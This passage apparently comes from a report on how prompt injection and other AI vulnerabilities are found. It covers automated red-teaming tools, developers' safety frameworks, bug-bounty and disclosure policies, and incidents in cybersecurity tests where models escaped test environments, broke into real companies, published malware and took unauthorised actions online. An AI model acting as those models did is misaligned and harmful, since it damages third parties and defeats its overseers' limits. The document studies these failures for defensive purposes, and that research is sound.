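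PISmith's larger set produced a weaker defence than RL-Hammer's in three of the four comparisons, but only one of the gaps is wide. The others are one or two tasks, and the two Llama sets were almost the same size. Even for the widest gap, 19 tasks against 11, Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives a probability of about 11% that a gap at least this large would arise by chance. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates show how the models did on tasks already known to be vulnerable rather than on ordinary ones.

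He and his colleagues think the tools got stuck because a tool that has found a working technique can keep earning rewards by repeating it in new wording. Both tools had features meant to encourage variety, but these measured differences in the text, so superficial changes counted as variety.

To check this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, and grouped the descriptions into a list of techniques. A model then rated, from 0 to 1, how fully the list explained attacks outside the collection. For RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B, the score levelled off near 0.20. PISmith's score stopped improving after the first two of nine rounds, so most of its later successes probably added little new.

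PIPETTE gives the attack tool an extra reward for unfamiliar techniques. If *s* is 1 when an injection works and 0 when it fails, and *E* is the rating for how well known techniques explain it, the extra reward is

*s* × (1 − *E*).

An attack earns almost nothing extra unless it is both original and successful. PIPETTE's collections were the largest for both models and produced the strongest defence in all four comparisons, so a large collection did not weaken the defence when its attacks were varied. He and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of variety may not be the only reason for the earlier gap, and they have not checked the ratings against human judgement.

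A tool designed to find varied attacks may succeed less often. Damianakis and Psounis ran their tool, AUTOPI, in two modes, with 529 attempts per scenario in each. Refining a strong known attack broke 67.0% of the scenarios using 20 techniques, while working through a catalogue of 34 techniques broke 42.9% using 31 of them. A developer who judged the modes by success rate would choose refinement and miss at least 11 techniques that work.

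According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google rewards its automated red-teaming system for finding new attack techniques rather than new wordings. OpenAI requires its own system to produce varied attacks, after it had settled on a narrow set when trained against a single defender.

Rewarding variety still doesn't make these tools search for new classes of vulnerability. AUTOPI tries known techniques from a catalogue. PIPETTE can discover a technique that no catalogue lists, but only if the technique makes an agent carry out an injected task. Both can find a wider range of prompt injections, but neither would have found the forged click in Claude for Chrome, which involved no hostile text.

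### Recording why an attack works

Testers who keep only successful attacks may struggle to tell why one later fails against a new version of a model. The developer may have removed the weakness, or the attack may no longer suit the model. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, address this by storing explanations. Before their system designs an attack, an AI agent writes down why the attack should work, what condition makes it possible, and what evidence would refute the explanation. The system then runs the attack in isolation, and another agent judges whether the result supports the explanation.

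The system keeps an explanation only after at least three confirmations, at least one of them from a successful attack. It must also meet the condition

(*c* + 1) / (*n* + 2) ≥ 0.6,

where *c* is the number of confirmations and *n* is the number of tests with a clear result. Three confirmations and one refutation are enough (4/6, or about 0.67), but three confirmations and two refutations are not (4/7, or about 0.57).

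The researchers tested 18 settings, combining three sets of scenarios, three models and two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The system kept 117 explanations, which fall into eight families. The largest family, in which agents accept a claim of authority without checking it, appeared in 15 of the 18 settings. Attacks based on the 117 explanations succeeded 47.0% of the time on tasks held back from the search, with one attempt per task, compared with 32.8% for the best rival search method.

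Part of that lead may come from using stronger models to write the attacks. Mao and colleagues ran their system on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but most of the rival searches used Qwen-3.7-Max. When they ran it on Qwen-3.7-Max against one of the three targets, it tied with the best of four rivals on one set of scenarios and led by about 11 points on another and about 1 point on the third. On one benchmark, attacks its creators had already published did slightly better than the new system.

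The researchers also used the explanations to write a repair for each family of attacks, aimed at the condition that made those attacks possible, such as a missing check on authority. On one set of scenarios, the combined repairs reduced the attack success rate by 41 points. The resulting rate was 14 points lower than with the best general-purpose defence.

Another result supports He and colleagues' point that success during a search is a poor guide to the search's value. Their system includes a critic, an agent that reviews the stored explanations every ten rounds. When the researchers removed the critic in one setting, the success rate during the search barely changed, falling from 74.00% to 72.46%, but the success rate on held-back tasks fell by nearly 18 percentage points.

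All eight families concern attacks through a user's messages or material the agent reads, because the researchers gave their system only those two routes. But stored explanations could help people recognise a new class. If an attack keeps working after a developer removes its supposed cause, the explanation is wrong, and testers have reason to look for another.

*Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents have also improved on published attack algorithms, mostly by recombining parts of existing ones.

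### What developers commit to

Developers' public safety policies commit them to very little searching for risks they haven't already named. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria. Every company scored 10% or less on identifying unknown risks, where 10% means barely acknowledging the subject. Amazon and G42 suggested that red teaming might turn up new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks", but no company described a process designed to find them. Every company also scored 10% or less on using red-team findings to revise its account of how harm could occur.

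These scores are based on companies' written frameworks, and companies may do more than they promise. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in 2022, but the assessment counts only practices in a company's current framework. The frameworks also concentrate on catastrophes such as AI-assisted biological weapons, so a company could be looking for new ways to attack its email assistant without mentioning this in its framework. The scores predate the framework Anthropic released in February 2026.

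Barnett and Thiergart explain that the omission matters because passing every test shows that a model is safe only if the tests cover every route to harm, which developers often cannot justify assuming. They want regulators to make developers publish and defend such assumptions, with review by outside experts, and to halt development if the defence is inadequate. Applied strictly, the rule could stop most work on advanced models, since nobody can prove that a list of possible dangers is complete. But a published list would at least give reviewers something to check. In several security tests in 2026, an assumption that reviewers could easily have checked turned out to be false.

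### Harm caused by the tests themselves

Models under test broke into real organisations' systems in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment, and had then reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) noted that the two companies' disclosures raised new questions about how laboratories secure their tests.

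In Anthropic's tests, a model tried to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The company told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that supplied the test environment.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published malware that ran on 15 real systems, and used what it obtained to enter a security company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model broke into another organisation's application but stopped after identifying the target as real. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic later found a fourth break-in,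 which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January 2026.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had repeatedly described what they encountered as simulated. It revised that explanation in September, after re-running parts of the incidents with altered evidence. It concluded that the models had tended to explain away signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their task recklessly. Mythos 5 did not meaningfully change its behavior when the evidence was clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said.

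Anthropic had run similar cybersecurity exercises since February 2025, when it gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 a set of 40 challenges. By 2026 its models could work alone for 10 to 34 hours and look for another route when they got stuck. The three break-ins disclosed in July used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, so persistence may have mattered more than expertise. A less capable model with the same accidental internet access would probably just have failed the exercise. As with Hardy's compiler, a change in one part of the system had made an existing setup dangerous.

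The five questions apply to test environments as well as products. An analyst asking what the model could now do would have had to test for a network connection, because both companies wrongly believed there was none. Anthropic says that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the runs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Better isolation would not have prevented every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case, reported on 4 August by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it access. Internet access can make a test more realistic, but testers have to weigh that benefit against the risk to outsiders.

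Anthropic said that its tests before release "did not anticipate" its four incidents. It had never run a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted area. When it built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models behaved similarly about 30% of the time. Before doing harm, the newer models always stated, correctly, that the exercise was simulated, so the result may not predict what they would do in the real world.

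Anthropic doesn't consider this a new kind of misbehaviour, because it had already seen milder forms. The accidental internet connection was also an ordinary mistake. The company underestimated how much harm the two could do together, and a tester looking only for new classes of vulnerability could have missed that too.

### Signs that a programme is only collecting variants

A team can look for several signs in its own records:

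- The number of successful attacks keeps rising, but the number of techniques doesn't. Damianakis and Psounis report that in PIMiner, another automated attack tool, two of seven strategies supplied about 80% of the examples it drew on.
- Training on the findings doesn't help against attacks from another source. In one experiment they cite, adding attacks that clustered around two templates raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%. They also report that when Anthropic trained models to recognise injections in tools' results, early versions became more likely to follow instructions hidden in text that a user had pasted.
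- A narrow search finds weaknesses that a broad one missed. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general automated attacker in 60% of scenarios, but resisted an attacker restricted to one technique in only 36%. The general attacker had evidently not tried that technique thoroughly.
- New tests come only from past incidents. Anthropic was right to add an exercise based on its four cases, but that exercise mainly checks for a failure the company already knows about.
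- Every finding fits a heading that the team chose before testing began. This may mean that the headings are good, but it can also mean that testers have no way to report anything else. The audit by Iyer and colleagues found large gaps even among known types of attack, so a team that relies on public benchmarks may be missing variants as well.
- Testers get no credit for harm outside the scoring rules. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, can have the same problem. A developer could give a few testers an early prototype and ask them to report anything an outsider can make it do that the previous version could not.

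## Why rewards, access and disclosure rules delay discovery

How academics earn credit, who could use the models, and how companies handle reports may all have delayed the discovery of prompt injection. Only the handling of reports has a documented effect on the timing, because Preamble reported the weakness privately 132 days before Willison's article made it widely known. The other two probably mattered too, but the evidence for them is indirect.

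### Why small edits were easy to publish

Academic work on attacks grew quickly around a problem that almost anyone could score. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that well over fifty recent papers followed nearly the same rules. The attacker receives a randomly chosen input *x*, whose correct label is *y*, and may add a change *δ* up to a fixed size *ε*. If *f* is the model, the attack succeeds when

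*f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y*, with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*.

The bars stand for a measure of size, such as the largest change to any single pixel. A researcher with a labelled dataset, a model and a value for *ε* can produce a percentage, and the next paper only has to report a better one.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the critique, had earlier helped introduce this way of scoring. He and his co-authors meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that a solution would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that the solutions had not carried over. They thought the large number of papers showed how measurable rules encourage follow-up work.

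Gilmer and colleagues showed that a defence could score well on a test and still fail against simple changes the test didn't cover. The best defence for a standard set of handwritten digits tolerated changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel, and nobody had broken it within that limit. When they changed only the background and left the digits alone, the defence failed every time. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused an error after a median of six attempts.

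Prompt injection doesn't fit the formula. The attacker can write anything, so there is no limit *ε*, and a chatbot's reply often has no single correct version to use as *y*. A researcher who got a one-sentence injection to work on a commercial product in 2021 would have had only an anecdote, with no earlier score to improve on.

*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes further obstacles that would have made such a finding hard to publish. Researchers have no agreed standard for which prompts count as new attacks. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so a reviewer may be unable to repeat a result. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) notes that language researchers are often expected to run experiments on many models and languages, an expectation that a trick on one product does not meet.

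### Critics within the field

Security specialists had complained for years that this research had little to do with real attacks. In the February 2021 talk *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Anderson counted more than 2,300 papers on attacking machine learning in six years. Almost 90% of the companies and government bodies in a then-recent survey said they were not equipped to protect their models.

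*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), a larger study that Anderson later joined, reviewed all 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 88 were about attacking or defending machine learning, and 78 of those considered only deep learning, the method behind today's large models. Real products usually surround such a model with other software. Facebook's spam filter, for example, has several layers, and few messages reach the one where most of the deep learning happens.

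Only three of the 88 papers gave the cost of an attack in money, and none counted human effort. Researchers usually counted queries to the model instead. Apruzzese and colleagues compared this measure with the results of a 2021 contest to get fake web pages past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their own expertise.

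Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for real attacks that used the field's methods. They found none in the AI Incident Database that they could trace to adversarial examples. A security company gave them about 9,000 phishing pages that its detector could not classify confidently in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and some of the others used tricks known for decades. People from industry had told them that "real attackers guess". The evidence is incomplete, since a successful attack may never appear in a public database, and they admit that they can't yet prove the claim in their title.

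Research on text had the same problem. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argued in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that most papers mixed up several purposes, such as improving security, evaluating models and producing extra training data. They collected datasets for security tasks and proposed a simple attack based on hand-made rules, which they thought was closer to what real attackers do. Their paper appeared five weeks after Willison's article, so it could not have helped anyone find prompt injection before then.

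Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues argue in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation, although companies use them inside larger systems. Such studies can easily miss prompt injection because it arises in the application.

But more realistic assumptions about attackers would not have been enough. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues described a voicemail or television advertisement that gets a home voice assistant to unlock a security system or buy something. This is close to indirect prompt injection, since a stranger's words control someone else's device. They also warned that if an attacker had an easier way to succeed than causing a labelling error, the usual rules might be missing something important. But they still defined success as causing a labelling error, and they classified the voice attack by whether a person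 in the room would become suspicious. They questioned the limit on the attacker's edits but not the assumption that the task was fixed.

### What fixed benchmarks achieved

Narrow rules also let researchers catch one another's mistakes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted and got around seven of them. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that this study and two others had shown to be weaker than first reported. Critics could show this because each defence came with a precise claim about a fixed task and a limited attacker.

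Researchers also had reasons unrelated to criminals for studying small changes to inputs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that tiny changes can reduce a model with superhuman accuracy to random guessing, which suggests that it makes decisions very differently from people. Goodfellow disagreed with part of the 2018 critique on similar grounds, and added a note that studying small changes was useful basic research that might help security later.

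Even so, the results were less comparable than the formula suggests. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) reports that each new attack beat its predecessors under a different experimental set-up, which could unfairly favour some attacks. It proposes a stricter shared benchmark to fix this.

Rando and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion to Gilmer and colleagues. They think the field is now worse off because it has given up narrow problems for vague ones. Even the toy problem remains largely unsolved after a decade, and a standard toy version of prompt injection would be hard to design. One of the four, Florian Tramèr, also co-wrote the security section of the 2021 Stanford report.

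The two positions are compatible if research is meant both to test defences against known kinds of attack and to find kinds that nobody has defined. A fixed benchmark is good for the first purpose but poor for the second. Rando and colleagues accept a similar division. They want each paper to state whether it aims to expose a real security problem or to advance scientific understanding, and they allow that a demonstration without a precise measure can be valuable when the harm is clear.

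It is unclear how much academic rewards delayed the discovery. I know of no researcher who found prompt injection in 2021 and gave up on it because no one would publish it. Within months of the attack becoming public, Perez and Ribeiro measured its success rates in a conventional experiment, so a one-sentence trick could become a paper. Rewards more likely influenced what researchers thought to try.

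### Who could use the models

At first, OpenAI controlled access to GPT-3 through a waiting list and offered its early instruction-following models to selected customers. The waiting list probably ended in November 2021, about two months before those models became the default.

If the November date is right, the waiting list can explain nine to eleven months of the delay, counting from OpenAI's first trials in January 2021. Preamble's report came another five to six months later. Restricted access can explain less of the delay if T0 is included, because outsiders could test that model from the autumn of 2021. Some OpenAI customers had access throughout, but none is known to have reported the weakness before May 2022.

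Wider access should still have helped. Suppose *n* people use a model, and each has a small chance *p* of finding and reporting a weakness in any one month. The expected wait for the first report is then roughly

1 / (*n* × *p*) months.

Ten times as many users would cut the wait for a discovery to a tenth. This assumes that people search independently, but ten researchers with the same idea of what an attack is may all miss the same thing. Opening access increases *n*, the number of users, while better rewards and clearer reporting rules increase *p*, the chance that each user finds and reports a vulnerability. In 2021 *p* was probably tiny, since few users had a product that a stranger could attack.

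OpenAI restricted access because it was worried about misuse, and a gradual release gave it time to learn how people used the model. Discovery still happened outside the laboratories despite the restriction.

Access is still a problem for researchers, in a different form. Apruzzese and colleagues found it hard to locate working systems that outsiders may attack for research, or to build realistic copies. Rando and colleagues note that researchers who test a commercial agent often can't see the steps between its input and its final action. In early 2025 they also thought few open models were good enough at using tools to serve as substitutes. That has become less of an obstacle, since the later competition run by Dziemian and colleagues included Kimi K2, whose parameters anyone can download.

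Many researchers study whichever models are easiest to obtain. Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language models, published from 2019 to 2024, and found that most covered attacks on, or defences of, freely available models, often old ones such as BERT. Their search terms favoured established topics such as backdoors, so the sample may under-represent work on prompt injection.

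### Legal protection for outside testers

A researcher who attacks a model on their own computer usually needs nobody's permission. According to Lent and colleagues, security researchers generally accept such testing even when it breaks a product's terms of use, but expect testers to get consent before attacking a service that runs on somebody else's machines. The most widely used models of 2021 and 2022 ran on OpenAI's machines, so under this norm testers needed OpenAI's consent.

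In the United States, much of a security researcher's legal risk depends on prosecutors' discretion. The Department of Justice revised its guidelines in 2022 to advise against prosecuting good-faith security research. Lent and colleagues stress that this is guidance and not law, so some research may remain unlawful even though prosecutors wouldn't bring charges. The guidance also doesn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account or suing.

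Companies can themselves offer protection through a safe-harbour clause, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the company's testing rules. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 companies that sell AI products and found such clauses in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI weaknesses and 18% of the other policies. In total, about 54 companies had one, or one in five of the sample.

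The rules around these clauses can be vague. Among the policies that didn't mention AI, 36% had a section on legal compliance, but three quarters of those sections named no law. One policy that did mention AI prohibited any action that might harm the company's language models, and a cautious tester could reasonably wonder whether that covers prompt injection.

There is no good evidence on how often fear of a lawsuit stops people from testing. Preamble tested GPT-3 and reported its finding to OpenAI the same day, and Goodside posted examples under his own name, but people who were too afraid to test would leave no record. Legal risk is therefore only a plausible cause of delay.

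### What vendors will accept

Many companies give people who find a weakness no public way to report it. Piao and colleagues found no public reporting channel at 96 of the 264 companies they examined (36%). Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and the rest offered little more than a contact address. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI weaknesses. Companies that build models did best, with only 8% lacking a channel.

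The researchers then counted which AI problems the policies explicitly accepted or excluded.

| Problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model (extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

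Only 14 companies named prompt injection, and 10 of them accepted it, which is less than 4% of the sample. Most of the others had not addressed the subject. That doesn't always mean they would refuse a report, since the company behind the coding tool Cursor has fixed prompt injection flaws even though its policy doesn't cover AI weaknesses.

Companies gave several reasons for excluding AI problems. Eight required more evidence of harm, and seven considered the model's behaviour expected. Five said outsiders couldn't reproduce the problem reliably, four considered the risk low, and two said they couldn't patch it. OpenAI, one of those two, directs problems with its models to a separate channel that pays nothing, because they "cannot be fixed directly".

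Nearly all of these objections would have applied to Goodside's translation example. The model had followed an instruction, as it was trained to do. The only result was a taunt, which the person typing had asked for. Some wordings failed in Selvi's tests, and nobody knew how to fix the cause. A new class of vulnerability will often look like this at first, because people can find it before anyone has built the products that make it dangerous. A rule that requires proof of harm therefore tends to reward late reports.

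Such rules are reasonable from a company's point of view. Google excludes jailbreaking partly because it affects only the user's own session, and a company that paid for every strange answer could receive more reports than its staff could read. A rule based on harm can also cover new classes of vulnerability that the company hasn't heard of, because a leak of customers' data qualifies whatever caused it. This probably explains why the policies accept data leaks and unauthorised actions so consistently. But such a rule doesn't cover a weakness found before it can cause a leak.

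Few companies try to fill that gap. Piao and colleagues found four that invited reports of unknown or new types of AI weakness. One of them, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, describes its list of categories as "not exhaustive". Five others accepted only well-known types of attack.

An application's developer may also be the wrong person to receive a vulnerability report. Someone who found prompt injection in a translation service could have told the service's developer, who could not retrain the model, or OpenAI, which had not written the service's prompt template. Piao and colleagues suggest that application companies either forward reports to the model's developer or publish which models they use.

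These policies can't explain much of the original delay. The researchers collected them years later, and only three companies in the sample changed their policies on AI in 2021 and 2022. In early 2022, the problem for someone who found a vulnerability was more a lack of rules than bad rules. Preamble reported prompt injection anyway and got a quick reply.

Piao and colleagues recount that another team got little response when it reported that hidden characters could disrupt several commercial language systems, and that most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time. In their own study, they found that company policies trailed research on model extraction by about seven years. Academics published the first such attack in 2016, and Google and Microsoft were the first in the sample to explicitly accept reports of it, in 2023. Some companies may have accepted such reports earlier under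 general rules, and the study would not capture internal testing.

### The four months of silence

In ordinary software security, someone who finds a vulnerability usually tells the company privately, gives it time to prepare a fix, and then publishes. Lent and colleagues recommend contacting the company 60 to 90 days before publication. On that schedule, Preamble would have published between 2 July and 1 August 2022, 42 to 72 days before Willison's article.

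An earlier announcement might not have reached many people. Neither @himbodhisattva's public question nor the paper by Branch and colleagues attracted wide attention before Goodside's examples did. Secrecy therefore added at most 132 days to the delay, and may have added far fewer.

Keeping quiet about a weakness fully protects users only if the company can fix it in less time (*F*) than an attacker would need to find it independently (*T*). Goodside's posts came 131 days after Preamble's report, so if he knew nothing of it, *T* was at most 131 days. *F* has turned out to be more than four years. Lent and colleagues point out more generally that a flaw in a model may be part of how it works or too expensive to train away, in which case the company can only advise users on how to limit the risk.

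Advice about prompt injection would have been useful to developers in May 2022. Remoteli.io, for instance, could have had a person approve its bot's replies. Precautions like this required no change to GPT-3, but developers had to know about the problem to take them, and OpenAI is the only company Preamble is known to have told.

Secrecy may also have prevented some harm. There is no known attack on a live product from those four months, whereas Twitter users hijacked the Remoteli.io bot four days after Goodside's posts. That episode did little damage, and there were few products to attack that summer, so I think earlier publication would have been better. But Preamble had found a very simple attack on a service with many customers and no defence, and it could not have known how little damage would follow.

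### Publishing a predicted weakness

Anyone who predicts a new class of vulnerability faces the same choice about disclosure, but with less evidence. A public warning helps developers design around the weakness, but it also helps attackers find it.

Attackers can be much faster. Lent and colleagues cite a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7, which found that attackers had used more than half of widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure. That figure excludes disclosed flaws that attackers did not exploit widely. Defenders usually have other work to do, and some must wait for a supplier to release a fix.

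A prediction made early enough avoids part of this problem, because attackers have nothing to attack yet. Greshake and colleagues published before OpenAI announced plugins, and Iqbal and colleagues published before MCP existed, when developers could still have changed their designs easily. The weakness appeared in the products anyway, so publishing early does not guarantee that anybody will act.

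Researchers can sometimes reduce the danger of disclosure by describing the cause of a vulnerability and leaving out the working attack. This works better for weaknesses that take skill to exploit than for prompt injection, where a description of the cause is nearly the attack itself. Anyone who hears that a model may follow instructions in text it was asked to translate can write such an instruction themselves.

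Lent and colleagues describe another option for when no single company can fix the problem. A finder can tell an emergency response team, an organisation that coordinates warnings about security flaws, or a trusted group of defenders. That might have suited prompt injection, which affected every developer who combined instructions with a stranger's text. But a warning that reaches thousands of developers is unlikely to stay secret, so the benefit would have been a head start of perhaps a few weeks.

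Security researchers generally reject long-term secrecy because secrets get out and because it gives users a false sense of safety. It also hides information from people who could have built on it. Academics who study language models often also skip warning the company privately before they publish. None of the 80 papers that Lent and colleagues examined reported contacting a company before publication, and 41 did not discuss ethics. Some researchers may have contacted a company without mentioning it, and those who attacked an old public model may have had nobody obvious to tell.

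### Documented and plausible causes

A restriction or habit counts as a documented cause of the delay only if it affected a known finder or a known date between January 2021 and September 2022.

| Suspected cause | What the record documents | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Academic rewards | Researchers concentrated on small edits and shared scores | That someone would otherwise have tested an inserted instruction |
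| Limited access | OpenAI restricted GPT-3 and its early instruction-following models | That a person on the waiting list would have found the weakness |
| Legal risk | US protection rests on guidance, and few companies promise not to sue | That anyone in 2021 or 2022 decided against testing |
| Companies' reporting rules | Most policies did not mention AI, even in 2025 | That a finder stayed silent for lack of a policy or payment |
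| Private disclosure | Preamble knew 132 days before the attack became widely known | That an earlier announcement would have attracted attention |

Institutional causes may matter more than this evidence suggests, because a history of discoveries leaves out people who were never curious, never got an account or never sent a report. Surveys of people who considered testing AI products and decided against it would help. Piao and colleagues also recommend studying the experiences of people who hunt for AI flaws.

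### Remedies and the evidence for them

Appeals to researchers seem to have had little effect by themselves. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues asked authors who claimed to improve security to name at least one real system and a believable attacker. Four years later Chen and colleagues made much the same complaint about research on text, and Apruzzese and colleagues made it about the field as a whole. Conference organisers have more influence, since they could accept short reports of new behaviour and judge them by whether others can reproduce it, though I have seen no trial of this.

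The evidence for bug bounties is better, at least in ordinary software. Piao and colleagues cite research showing that bounties bring in more reports, often for less money than a company would spend on its own security work. More reports need not mean more kinds of weakness, as was the case with the automated attack tools. For AI, the researchers found only 33 programmes with public information on rewards. Twenty paid the same for AI weaknesses as for others, nine generally paid more and four paid less. Nobody has compared what these programmes discovered, and Piao and colleagues leave the effect of different policies to future work.

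They also recommend that companies without a policy publish an email address, which costs almost nothing, and that companies that accept reports without paying start to pay for them. Apruzzese and colleagues want companies to go further and release outlines of how their systems fit together, so that researchers can attack realistic copies. The outlines would also show outsiders, including criminals, where text from strangers enters those systems.

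Safe-harbour clauses also cost companies little, and their benefit has not been measured either. Companies that offer them tend to have more complete policies in other respects, so simply comparing companies with and without the clause could not isolate its effect.

None of these measures specifically rewards a person who finds a new cause before it can do harm. A company could offer a small, fixed payment for reports that show an outsider influencing a model in a way the company's policy doesn't list, without requiring proof of damage. In May 2022, someone who made GPT-3 mislabel a sentence about a banana could have received such a payment. The company would also have to pay for some reports that turned out to be unimportant.
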